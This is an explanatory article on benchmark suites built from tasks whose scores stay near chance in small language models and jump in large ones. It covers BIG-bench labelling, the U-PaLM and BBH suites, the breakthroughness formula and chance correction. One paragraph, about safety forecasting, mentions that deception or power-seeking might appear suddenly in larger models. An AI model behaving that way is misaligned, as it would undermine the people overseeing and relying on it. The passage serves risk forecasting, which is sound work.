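# Choosing benchmark tasks that are flat in small models and jump in large ones, and the risks of that choice

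## Scaling curves and why anyone would pick tasks that jump

A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most suites group their tasks by subject or difficulty, but a few select them by how scores change as models get larger. The builders of these suites keep only tasks on which small models do no better than guessing and a much larger model suddenly does well. Google did this in 2022, when it picked 21 tasks to evaluate a language model called U-PaLM. These "jump tasks" have several good uses, but the way people find them also creates risks.

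### Scale and model families

A language model predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its predictions depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training changes those numbers, over and over, so that the model gives more probability to the token that really came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, split a model's scale into three quantities: the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the training compute $C$, which is the total amount of arithmetic that training takes. The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. As a rough estimate,

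$$C \approx 6ND$$

Running the model over one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or $3.15 \times 10^{23}$, FLOPs.

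A model family is a set of models that share a design and a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. PaLM, the Google model from which U-PaLM descends, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Comparing models within a family keeps most other things equal, but not all. For example, OpenAI used a lower learning rate for its larger models. Parameter count is a poor guide to scale when comparing models from different families. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists DeepMind's Chinchilla at 70 billion parameters and its older Gopher at 280 billion, but training them took nearly the same compute because Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text.

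Kaplan and colleagues measured how loss changes with scale. Loss is high when a model gives little probability to the token that comes next. With enough data, it falls smoothly as models grow, following $L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a constant, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. A developer can therefore forecast the loss of a large model from a few small ones, but scores on particular tasks change less smoothly.

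### From a prompt to a curve

Evaluators test a model that only continues text by putting the task into the text. In few-shot prompting, which Brown and colleagues made popular, the prompt opens with some solved examples, such as addition problems with their answers, and ends with an unsolved one. The model then writes what comes next, without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues typically gave 10 to 100 examples, about as many as the model could take in at once.

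On a multiple-choice task, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation, and the question counts as correct if the right option scores highest. (Longer options are less probable because they contain more tokens, so Brown and colleagues usually compared the probability per token.) With four options, guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right. Under exact match, the model has to write the answer itself, and the answer must match the reference completely. Guessing then scores about zero, and so does a model that always gets all but one digit of a numerical answer right.

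To draw a scaling curve, an evaluator gives every model in a family the same questions, computes one score per model, and plots the scores against parameters or training compute. The horizontal axis is normally logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. Within most families, compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters, so the curve has a similar shape on either axis. The line between two points is only a drawing aid, and it can span a large gap. A PaLM curve has three points, and each step between them multiplies the compute by about eight or nine.

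### Three shapes

The scores below are invented. They are percentages correct on three tasks with four options each, so guessing gives 25.

| Parameters | Steady rise | Flat throughout | Flat, then jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 31 | 24 | 26 |
| 8 billion | 42 | 26 | 24 |
| 60 billion | 55 | 25 | 27 |
| 500 billion | 68 | 26 | 68 |

Someone who had seen only the first three rows could have guessed the last score of the steadily rising task fairly well, but would have expected about 26 on the jump task. The two tasks have the same score in the bottom row and differ only in the smaller models' scores.

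GPT-3's results include all three shapes. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the few-shot score rose at every one of the eight sizes: 7.0, 16.3, 26.5, 32.1, 42.3, 51.6, 57.5 and 71.2%. The score for restoring a word from its reversed spelling stayed flat, and was only 0.44% even for the largest model. The score for three-digit addition jumped. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

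Even in this much-cited case, researchers place the jump at different scales. Brown and colleagues saw it between the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models. Wei and colleagues list 13 billion parameters as the scale at which three-digit addition and subtraction emerge, so they count the rise to 8% as emergence.

Loss can fall smoothly while performance on three-digit addition jumps. Loss averages over an enormous variety of text, and three-digit sums are such a tiny part of it that a sudden change there barely moves the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict from day to day than as a seasonal average.

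### Emergent abilities and BIG-bench

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On few-shot tasks, this means that the score stays near random up to some scale and then rises well above random. They therefore argue that nobody could have predicted the ability just by extending the trend of the smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this definition but notes that critics attribute the suddenness to the choice of metric.

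The claim that smaller models lack an ability covers only the models tested so far, so a task's label may change when a new model arrives. This happened to Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where chance is 50%. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's left-to-right design was at fault and suggested trying one that reads context in both directions. Chinchilla did no better than chance either. Then PaLM, also a left-to-right model but with roughly eight times GPT-3's training compute, rose above chance at 540 billion parameters, which turned the same task from flat to jumping.

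Most of the jump tasks that researchers discuss come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers and released in 2022. The tasks range from unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian to working out whether walking directions lead back to the starting point. Its repository also holds scores for models such as GPT-3 and Gopher, so researchers can look for curves of a given shape without running every model themselves.

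### Reasons for choosing jump tasks

One reason to pick tasks that jump is to leave room for improvement. If a task is easy enough for small models, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters may already score close to full marks, and a better model can't score much higher. A task that models have only just begun to solve usually leaves more room, though some jumps go nearly all the way to the top. PaLM 540B already scored 97.7% on crass_ai, a commonsense task in Google's suite, before anyone tried to improve on it.

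Google also wanted to know whether a change in training could bring an ability to smaller models. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained PaLM a little further on a mixture of exercises that included filling in missing stretches of text. This added about 0.16% to the training compute of the 540-billion-parameter model. If PaLM needs 540 billion parameters to do a task at all, but the 62-billion model can do it after the extra training, the ability now takes about a ninth of the original training compute. The change should also be easy to see, because the smaller model goes from guessing to doing the task. On a task where scores rise steadily with model size, the same improvement might add only a few points.

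Abilities that first appear only in large models can sometimes be achieved in smaller ones. Wei and colleagues recount that fine-tuning models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, until another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. They wanted thresholds to come down partly so that researchers without access to the largest models could study these abilities too. Wei and Tay (2022) also gave cost as a motive in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*. Because compute is expensive, they thought it worth asking whether better architectures or training methods could unlock abilities without more of it.

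Safety researchers have a different use for jump tasks, because they want advance warning of the abilities a larger model will have. Three-digit addition is harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that harmful capabilities might arrive in the same way, absent from every smaller model and hard to anticipate. If so, a developer who tests a small model and finds no dangerous abilities has learned little about the large one. Wei and colleagues mention inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the risks that might appear only in future models.

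The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that researchers still cannot reliably predict when AI systems will have certain capabilities. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), forecasters now try to predict specific behaviours directly, because they cannot predict individual abilities from a smooth trend in loss. These behaviours include power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemical synthesis.

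Some recent work tracks when abilities appear during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities arrive abruptly, at moments that vary with a model's random starting parameters, and that larger models acquire them more often and earlier. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict that moment. Howe trained 30 small models, differing only in their random seed, to see when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. A simpler mechanism that attends to the previous token formed first. The order in which the models formed this mechanism almost perfectly matched the order in which they later learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. These were tiny models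 learning an artificial language, and the forecasts concern time within a training run, so they do not yet show what a model ten times larger will do.

One of Howe's failures is relevant to suites of jump tasks. Howe built a second artificial language in which the early mechanism was useful in its own right, and trained 10 models in a way that made induction impossible to learn. The mechanism formed in all 10, and the simple forecasting rule raised a false alarm for each. A stricter rule, which also required an early sign in the model's behaviour, raised none. In the first language, the simple rule had raised no false alarms on 15 models that could not learn induction, so Howe found its weakness only by testing harder cases in which no jump was coming. A suite that contains only tasks that jumped has no cases without a jump, so a forecaster who always predicts a jump would get full marks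 on it.

All of these uses require a list of jump tasks, which researchers usually draw up by looking at scores. Tay and colleagues looked at PaLM's scores at its three sizes, picked tasks that stayed relatively flat at 8 and 62 billion parameters and rose sharply at 540 billion, and then reported U-PaLM's gains over PaLM 540B on those same tasks. PaLM's scores therefore helped decide which tasks entered the suite and also served as the baseline for the result. Any score contains some luck, from the particular test questions or the particular training run, and any luck that helped a task into the suite is also in the baseline. Claims about suddenness have the same problem, because a collection of curves chosen for their jumps will be full of jumps, however rare they are among tasks in general.

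## How tasks have been sorted by the shape of their curves

There is no agreed test for whether a task's curve counts as a jump. Some researchers have judged the curves by eye, and others have used a formula. BIG-Bench Hard consists of tasks on which the best models still did worse than people, regardless of the shape of the curves. All three approaches drew on BIG-bench but produced rather different lists.

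### Sorting 210 curves by eye

Wei and colleagues labelled 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand to find out which kinds tend to be emergent. The curves came mainly from GPT-3, PaLM and LaMDA, an earlier Google model family with up to 137 billion parameters.

Their definition of emergence sets no numerical threshold for how close to random the early scores must be or how far above random the later ones must rise. They acknowledged that this was subjective, but thought any fixed cut-off would be just as subjective. Instead, two of them worked through the tasks together and labelled a task emergent only when both were confident. They also published the label of every task, so other people can check their choices, but not how often the two would have disagreed if they had worked separately.

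| Label | Tasks | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | Scores rise predictably with model size |
| Emergent | 67 | Near random, then well above it |
| Flat | 45 | No model does better than random |
| Other | 40 | None of the above |

By this count, about a third of BIG-bench tasks are emergent. The "other" group includes 27 tasks on which models beat chance but larger ones did no better than smaller ones, five on which larger models did worse, three with too few questions to judge, and three with incomplete results. One of the remaining two was a set of arithmetic problems on which scores jumped at about 1 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called it emergent at that size but said it fitted none of their categories. They did count a modified arithmetic task that jumped at 13 billion, so their emergent label has an unstated minimum model size.

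After labeling the tasks, they looked for a pattern in subject matter, using keywords that contributors had attached to their tasks. The keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share, which surprised them because some of the first known examples of emergence were arithmetic tasks. Flat curves were easier to explain. For example, eight of the 13 visual reasoning tasks were flat, and the models were not built to process images. They found no clear trend in which types of task jump. Someone who wants a suite of jump tasks therefore has to look at scores rather than choose by subject alone.

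Jason Wei, the first author, later published a longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which gives the model at which each of its 67 BIG-bench tasks emerged. The other 70 entries are 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU (a benchmark of exam-style questions), seven individual tasks, and 12 prompting or training techniques. The compute figures below come from Wei and colleagues.

| Model at which the task emerged | Tasks | Training compute (FLOPs) |
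|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 13B | 2 | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| GPT-3 175B | 15 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| LaMDA 137B | 8 | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| PaLM 8B | 3 | $3.7 \times 10^{22}$ |
| PaLM 62B | 14 | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| PaLM 540B | 25 | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

Wei and colleagues list each task only once, so they left a task out of the PaLM group if it had already emerged in GPT-3 or LaMDA, whatever its PaLM curve looked like. The labels therefore reflect results across several model families rather than the shape of a single scaling curve.

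Three of the tasks are classed as emerging at PaLM 8B, the smallest PaLM model, so PaLM's own curve on them has no flat part. They count as emergent because GPT-3 and LaMDA stayed near random, even though the largest GPT-3 had about eight times as much training compute as PaLM 8B. Under a definition that compares models within one family, these three are not jump tasks.

The 14 tasks listed under PaLM 62B did jump within the PaLM family, but scale can't fully explain those jumps either. PaLM 62B has fewer parameters and less training compute than the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, which still scored no better than chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from training data with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from design differences such as splitting numbers into digits. They couldn't test this because training models with each difference removed would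 have cost too much.

### More categories, and labels that change

A more recent study, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), uses six labels instead of four. It re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested a range of models, plotting scores against each model's loss on a fixed body of text instead of its size. The study counted a task as predictable if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this standard.

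The other 28 went into five groups. In the "inverse" group, better models score worse, and in the "nonmonotonic" group, scores change direction as models get better. Scores on "noisy" tasks improve, but erratically, and scores on "trendless" tasks show no pattern. The "breakthrough" group, which is the closest to jump tasks, contains curves that an S-shape fits better than a straight line.

Separate groups for noisy and trendless curves help anyone choosing a suite, because a noisy curve can look like a jump if its last point happens to be high. Wei and colleagues had to put tasks with such curves under "other" or one of the three main labels.

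Lourie and colleagues also checked whether a task keeps its label from one study to another. Ten of the tasks appear in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, which used some of the same training text. The curve for one of them, CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge), changed direction in Gadre's results but rose cleanly in Magnusson's. The two studies differed in model design, prompt wording and the number of answer options.

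BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in Magnusson's results. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to the models being too similar, with losses in a narrow range. The trend was easier to see in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range. A flat curve can therefore mean that the models did not differ enough to show a trend, and adding stronger or weaker models may change how the task is classified.

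### The suite built for U-PaLM

Tay and colleagues called their 21 tasks the BIG-bench emergent suite, or BBES. They considered tasks on which PaLM's scores stayed flat until 540 billion parameters, as well as tasks on which even PaLM 540B still scored near random. Their criterion was inspired by that of Wei and colleagues, and neither has numerical cut-offs.

The suite therefore mixes tasks on which performance jumped with tasks that PaLM 540B still can't do, which have not jumped, at least not for PaLM. Accordingly, Tay and colleagues describe only a subset of the tasks as emergent in their introduction. Including the unsolved tasks was reasonable, because they wanted to know whether their extra training would unlock abilities, and tasks that PaLM can't do are a good place to look. But the suite's name doesn't reflect this mixture, and they don't state which criterion each task met.

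Of the 21 tasks in BBES, 19 are among the 25 that Wei lists as emerging at PaLM 540B. The exceptions are navigate and strategyqa.

Wei and colleagues labelled Navigate, the task about walking directions, as flat, with no model doing better than random. The task has two possible answers, so guessing gets 50%, and PaLM 540B scored 55.3%. It presumably entered the suite as an unsolved task.

Strategyqa is a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. PaLM 540B scored 73.9% on it, so it was not one of the unsolved tasks. Wei lists it as emerging with GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters. This need not conflict with BBES, because Wei lists only the first model to succeed. PaLM 62B had slightly less training compute than the largest GPT-3, so PaLM's curve could well have stayed flat at 62 billion parameters and risen at 540 billion.

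A third task, hyperbaton, matches Wei's list, but its label seems inconsistent with navigate's. Wei lists hyperbaton as emerging at PaLM 540B and navigate as flat, yet both tasks have two options per question, and PaLM 540B scored slightly lower on hyperbaton (54.2%) than on navigate. If the labels rest on similar scores, the two tasks should have had the same label. The labels may instead rest on different runs from the scores that Tay and colleagues report, which come from prompts with five solved examples. Tay and colleagues name hyperbaton, navigate and geometric_shapes among the tasks that PaLM struggles with.

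Six of Wei's 25 tasks are missing from BBES:

- code_line_description
- cs_algorithms
- elementary_math_qa
- english_russian_proverbs
- hinglish_toxicity
- temporal_sequences

According to Wei's list, all six had the right kind of curve. Tay and colleagues describe how they selected the suite but give no reason there for leaving the six out. The reason may be mundane, such as an evaluation that failed to run. But six out of 25 is nearly a quarter of the eligible tasks, and a reader can't tell whether they were dropped before or after anyone had seen U-PaLM's results on them. Wei and Tay co-wrote both papers, so they probably had access to the longer list.

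The omissions matter more because Tay and colleagues used the suite to measure U-PaLM's improvement, not just as an illustration. Adding six tasks can change an average over 21.

### Hard tasks are a different set

BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH, is another selection from BIG-bench, made by Suzgun and colleagues in 2022. Tay and colleagues mention that it overlaps with their own suite without being identical. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, list the rules. Suzgun and colleagues removed every task that

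- had more than three subtasks,
- had fewer than 103 examples,
- had no scores from human raters to compare with,
- used a scoring rule other than multiple choice or exact match, or
- had a reported model score above that of the average human rater.

This left 23 tasks. The minimum of 103 questions per task leaves 100 for the test after three are used as examples in the prompt. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Suzgun and colleagues then randomly sampled up to 250 questions per subtask, for a total of 6,511.

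None of these rules refers to small models. The difficulty rule compares only the best model with the average person, so it depends on a single point of the curve. Suppose people average 80% on a task, and models of increasing size score 30, 40, 50 and 60%. The task qualifies for BBH even though its curve rises steadily. If the smaller models had all stayed at 30% and the largest had jumped to 85%, that jump would have disqualified the task, because the largest model would have beaten the average person.

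Sorting the 23 tasks by the labels that Wei and colleagues gave them shows how mixed the suite is.

| Label | Tasks in BBH |
|---|---|
| Emergent (9) | causal judgement, disambiguation QA, geometric shapes, hyperbaton, logical deduction, snarks, sports understanding, temporal sequences, word sorting |
| Flat (6) | formal fallacies, multistep arithmetic, navigate, salient translation error detection, tracking shuffled objects, web of lies |
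| Smoothly increasing (4) | date understanding, object counting, penguins in a table, reasoning about colored objects |
| Other (4) | boolean expressions, Dyck languages, movie recommendation, ruin names |

Nine of the 23 BBH tasks (39%) are emergent, compared with 32% for BIG-bench as a whole, so choosing hard tasks raised the share only a little. On movie recommendation, one of the other 14 BBH tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones. BBH and BBES share only five tasks: causal judgement, geometric shapes, hyperbaton, navigate and snarks. A result on one suite is therefore weak evidence of what the result on the other would have been.

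BBH has some advantages over BBES as a suite. Its selection rules are mostly numerical, so another group could apply them and get nearly the same list of tasks. Unlike BBES, it also sets a minimum number of questions per task, which keeps out very small tasks, whose scores are noisy.

Kearns has since measured how closely BBH scores follow model size, using results for 4,395 openly available models on 19 of the tasks. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores against the logarithm of the parameter count. The fit accounted for 52% of the variation in scores on ruin names, the highest share for any task, but only 12% on web of lies. Ruin names is one of the tasks on which Wei and colleagues had seen no relation between score and scale.

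Kearns's fits don't directly contradict the 2022 labels, because they pool models with 64 different architectures and so aren't scaling curves in the usual sense. They do show that the labels describe the models of 2022. Anyone using those labels to pick tasks for newer models should redraw the curves.

### Two formulas

The authors of BIG-bench wanted to score the shape of a curve without relying on anyone's eye, and proposed two statistics, linearity and breakthroughness. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate them. Put the models in order of size, call their scores $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_n$, and let $d_i = y_{i+1} - y_i$ be the step from one model to the next. Then linearity $L$ and breakthroughness $B$ are

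$$L = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(d_i^2)}} \qquad\qquad B = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median}(d_i^2)}}$$

Here $I$ is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the model with the highest score is smaller than the model with the lowest. Tasks on which scores fall with scale therefore get negative values.

The two measures differ only in the denominator, where $L$ uses the mean of the squared steps and $B$ uses the median. A single large step raises the mean, which makes $L$ small, but has little effect on the median. If the other steps are tiny, the median is tiny too, so $B$ is large.

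Take five models that score 25, 26, 24, 27 and 70%. The steps are 1, −2, 3 and 43, and their squares are 1, 4, 9 and 1,849. The highest score minus the lowest is 70 − 24 = 46. The median of the squares is halfway between 4 and 9, or 6.5, and its square root is about 2.55. The mean is 465.75, with a square root of about 21.6. So

$$B = \frac{46}{2.55} \approx 18.0 \qquad\qquad L = \frac{46}{21.6} \approx 2.1$$

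If five models instead score 25, 36, 47, 59 and 70%, the steps are 11, 11, 12 and 11, and the range is 45. The median squared step is 121 and the mean is 126.75, which gives $B = 45/11 \approx 4.1$ and $L = 45/11.3 \approx 4.0$. As intended, the leap has the higher breakthroughness and the steady rise has the higher linearity.

Linearity can be at most $k$, the number of steps in the curve, and reaches that maximum only if all the steps are equal. A curve that is flat except for one leap has a linearity of $\sqrt{k}$. With four steps, the maximum is therefore 4, and the curve with one leap has a linearity of 2. Breakthroughness has no maximum, but it also equals $k$ when all the steps are equal.

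Neither statistic can therefore be compared between families with different numbers of models. For example, GPT-3's scores on TriviaQA rise steadily and give $B \approx 6.9$ and $L \approx 6.7$. This curve is no more sudden than the steady five-model curve above, but its breakthroughness is higher than that curve's 4.1 because its eight model sizes give seven steps instead of four.

### Where the formulas fail

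Having only three models causes a worse problem. Three models give two steps, and the median of two numbers equals their mean, so breakthroughness and linearity equal each other on every curve, and both are highest for a steady rise.

If three models score 24, 27 and 68% on a task, the steps between scores are 3 and 41. Their squares are 9 and 1,681, which have a mean and median of 845. Dividing the range, 44, by the square root of 845 gives a breakthroughness $B$ and a linearity $L$ of about 1.5. A task with scores of 42, 55 and 68% has two equal steps, so $B = L = 2$, and ranking by breakthroughness would put this steady task above the one that jumps.

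PaLM has only three sizes, so nobody could have used this formula to pick BBES from PaLM's scores alone. It would have favoured the wrong tasks. With three points, a cruder measure such as the last step minus the first works better, giving 38 for the jump and 0 for the steady rise.

A different failure occurs when most steps are exactly zero. This may happen under exact-match scoring, where small models often get nothing right. The table shows this and other cases, all with invented scores.

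| Scores (%), smallest model first | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 26, 24, 27, 70 | 18.0 | 2.1 |
| 25, 36, 47, 59, 70 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 70 | undefined | 2.0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 70 | 990 | 2.0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.001, 0.7 | 990 | 2.0 |
| 25, 25.5, 24.5, 26, 70 | 35.7 | 2.1 |
| 25, 26, 24, 47, 70 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In the third row, three of the four steps are zero, so the median is zero and the formula divides by zero. Breakthroughness is therefore undefined for about as clear a jump as there could be. If the fourth model gets one question in a thousand right, the value becomes 990. The two curves are almost equally sudden, so a sorting rule that treats them this differently is not measuring suddenness.

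The fifth row has the same value as the fourth, although the largest model in it gets only 0.7% of the questions right. Dividing every score by 100 shrinks the range and the steps equally, so the result doesn't change. Breakthroughness measures how uneven a rise is, so anyone who uses it to choose tasks needs a separate rule for how large the rise must be.

The jump in the sixth row is nearly the same as in the first, but the small models' scores vary half as much, so breakthroughness doubles. Much of that variation is due to chance, which a longer test reduces. Two tasks with equally sudden jumps can therefore get very different breakthroughness values because one has more questions.

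The last row differs from the first only in the fourth model, which scores 47% instead of 27%. The scores still stay flat for three models and then climb steeply, but the climb now takes two steps. Since two of the four steps are large, the median is no longer small, and breakthroughness drops from 18.0 to 2.8, which is lower than for the steady rise. The same could happen if a developer trained an extra model in the middle of a jump. Whether a task looks like a breakthrough therefore depends partly on which sizes developers train, and families with wide gaps between sizes are more likely to show the whole jump in one step.

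### The formulas in use

Researchers have used these statistics despite their faults. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) calculated breakthroughness, which they called "emergence score", for BIG-bench tasks across model families and scoring rules. Their chart runs up to 600. A rise of 60 points gives a value of 600 only if the typical step is about a tenth of a point, so very high values probably reflect how little the scores varied in the flat part more than how far they rose.

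Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that a high score "only suggests emergence", and they repeated their analysis with the labels that Wei and colleagues had assigned by hand. The formula was meant to replace judgement by eye, but they still needed that judgement to check its results.

They also warned that anyone sorting BIG-bench has a very large number of curves to choose from. It has at least 220 tasks, and they counted about 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (their paper says about a million, which seems to be a mistake). Even if performance never improved suddenly, some of these curves would probably look like jumps by chance. Anyone who sorts tasks without allowing for this will find jump tasks in any large enough pool.

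*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) also uses the two terms to name groups of tasks. It compares 12 BIG-bench tasks with a linearity pattern and six with a breakthroughness pattern, plotting scores against perplexity, which is derived from the loss and falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Accuracy rose gradually on the 12 linearity tasks. On the other six, it rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, and the gap between the perplexity of the right and wrong answers began to widen at the same point for the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters. So the two groups differed in more than the shape of the accuracy curves used to sort them. But the breakthroughness group had only six tasks, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the pattern.

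Zhao and colleagues applied the formulas to training runs instead of tasks. They trained small models to count, using 250 random seeds at each size, and tested them on longer sequences than they had seen in training. Then they drew a scaling curve for each seed and looked for the seeds with the highest breakthroughness and those with the highest linearity. One seed produced a sudden jump and another a nearly straight line, although the task, training data and settings were the same. Most of the curves behind Wei's labels, and those behind BBES, come from large models that are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so whoever sorted the curves had to rely on the runs available.

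## What counts as near-random performance

Calling a task a jump task means judging that the small models' scores are near chance and the large model's score is not. Without a stated threshold, people can judge the same task differently, as the conflicting labels for navigate and hyperbaton show. PaLM 540B scored only 4 to 5 points above chance on both, and it is impossible to tell which label is right without knowing how many questions were used. With 200 questions per task, a guesser could easily reach either score by luck, but with 500, both scores would pass the usual test for being better than guessing.

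### Finding the baseline

A guesser who picks among $k$ options with equal probability has a $1/k$ chance of choosing the right answer, whichever it is, and so gets $1/k$ of the questions right on average. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) shows that this holds even if some answers are correct more often than others.

If the number of options varies, the baseline is the average of $1/k$ over the questions, where $k$ is the number of options in each question. A test with equal numbers of two-option and four-option questions has a baseline of 37.5%. Dividing 1 by the average number of options, three, gives 33.3%, which is too low. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, calculates the baseline separately for each item. An item that requires both a yes-or-no answer and a choice from four options has a baseline of 1/2 × 1/4, or 12.5%.

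Mistakes in the chance baseline can be large. In *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, a forum user, recojt, pointed out that the documentation of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, gave a baseline of 50% for a task whose questions have two to five options. The maintainers replied that they used 20%, assuming every question had five options. A score of 45% would be below chance with the 50% baseline but 25 points above chance with the 20% baseline.

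Some ways of guessing score higher than $1/k$ when one answer is more common than the others. Suppose the right answer to 70% of the questions on a yes-or-no test is "no". Tossing a coin gets 50%, answering "no" at random 70% of the time gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, and always answering "no" gets 70%. Statisticians call the share of the most common answer the maximum chance criterion, and the brain-signal study *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity* used it as its baseline.

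This matters for scaling curves because the way a model guesses can change with its size. If the small models answer "yes" and "no" more or less evenly and a larger one has learned that "no" is more common, perhaps from the solved examples in the prompt, the score can jump from 50% to 70% even though the larger model understands the questions no better. A selector can guard against this by using the higher of the two baselines, or by using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the right answers beyond what the model's own mix of answers would produce by chance. A model that always answers "no" has a kappa of zero. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about the characters in a text, reports both kappa and accuracy.

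Even the higher baseline can fail to account for clues in the wording. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026) tests whether models can identify how one sentence bears on another in two languages of Cameroon, with three possible answers. Some models received only the second sentence, so they could not have worked out the relation. One of them still answered 60 of 114 questions correctly (53%), while uniform guessing would average 38. A model can therefore score well above chance without the ability the task was meant to test.

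The baseline for free-form answers is usually close to zero, but it can be higher. If every answer is a whole number from 1 to 10, a model that always writes the most common one may get 15 or 20% right. Whoever selects the tasks therefore has to look at the answers as well as the format.

### Correcting for chance

The chance-corrected score puts guessing at 0 and perfection at 1:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}$$

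*The Depth Ceiling* (2026), a study of planning in language models, uses this formula because the meaning of an accuracy score depends on the number of answer options. An accuracy of 70% gives a corrected score of 0.40 with two options but 0.67 with ten. BIG-bench uses the same formula with a low and a high bound for each task. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) points out that the high bound can be harder to set than the low one. For instance, even a perfect model won't reach 100% if some reference answers are wrong.

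*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on Gopher, describes a simpler correction for chance on 62 BIG-bench tasks. It subtracts the score expected from random guessing on each question, without rescaling the result. The broad pattern of results stayed the same, but the corrected scores followed model size more closely than the raw scores did.

The table shows the same raw gain at three places on an invented two-option task, with corrected scores multiplied by 100.

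| Score before and after (%) | Raw gain (points) | Relative gain | Corrected score | Relative gain in corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 → 57 | 6 | 11.8% | 2 → 14 | 600% |
| 52 → 58 | 6 | 11.5% | 4 → 16 | 300% |
| 90 → 96 | 6 | 6.7% | 80 → 92 | 15% |

The gain in corrected points is 12 in every row. The last column varies widely because it divides that gain by the starting corrected score, which is almost zero near chance. Starting at 51% instead of 52% doubles the percentage gain, although a one-point difference may be due to luck. At exactly 50%, the percentage gain is undefined.

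Ordinary relative percentages have the opposite fault on a two-option task. Dividing by the 52% in the second row makes the gain look small, because a guesser would get most of that score. On free-form tasks, where guessing scores zero, ordinary percentages also become very large when the starting score is low. For example, Tay and colleagues list U-PaLM's rise from 7.6% to 12.5% on physics_questions as a gain of 64.5%. Corrected points avoid both problems.

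Correcting for chance on a two-option task doubles every difference between scores, including those due to luck, so it doesn't make the scores more precise. The corrected curve can look more dramatic than the raw one, even though both contain the same evidence.

### Near random as a statistical claim

Guessers rarely score exactly the baseline. If each of $n$ questions has a probability $p$ of a lucky hit, the standard error of the score, which is the typical size of its random variation, is

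$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Wei and colleagues note that the logical arguments task, which they call emergent, has only 32 questions. On a two-option task of that size, the standard error for random guessing is 8.8 percentage points, so a guesser could easily score 41% or 59%.

The binomial test makes this exact. It adds up the probabilities of every result at least as good as the one observed:

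$$P(X \ge r) = \sum_{i=r}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Researchers conventionally treat a score as better than guessing if a guesser would score at least that high no more than 5% of the time. With 32 two-option questions, a guesser gets 21 or more right 5.5% of the time and 22 or more right 2.5% of the time, so the threshold is 22 correct, or 69%.

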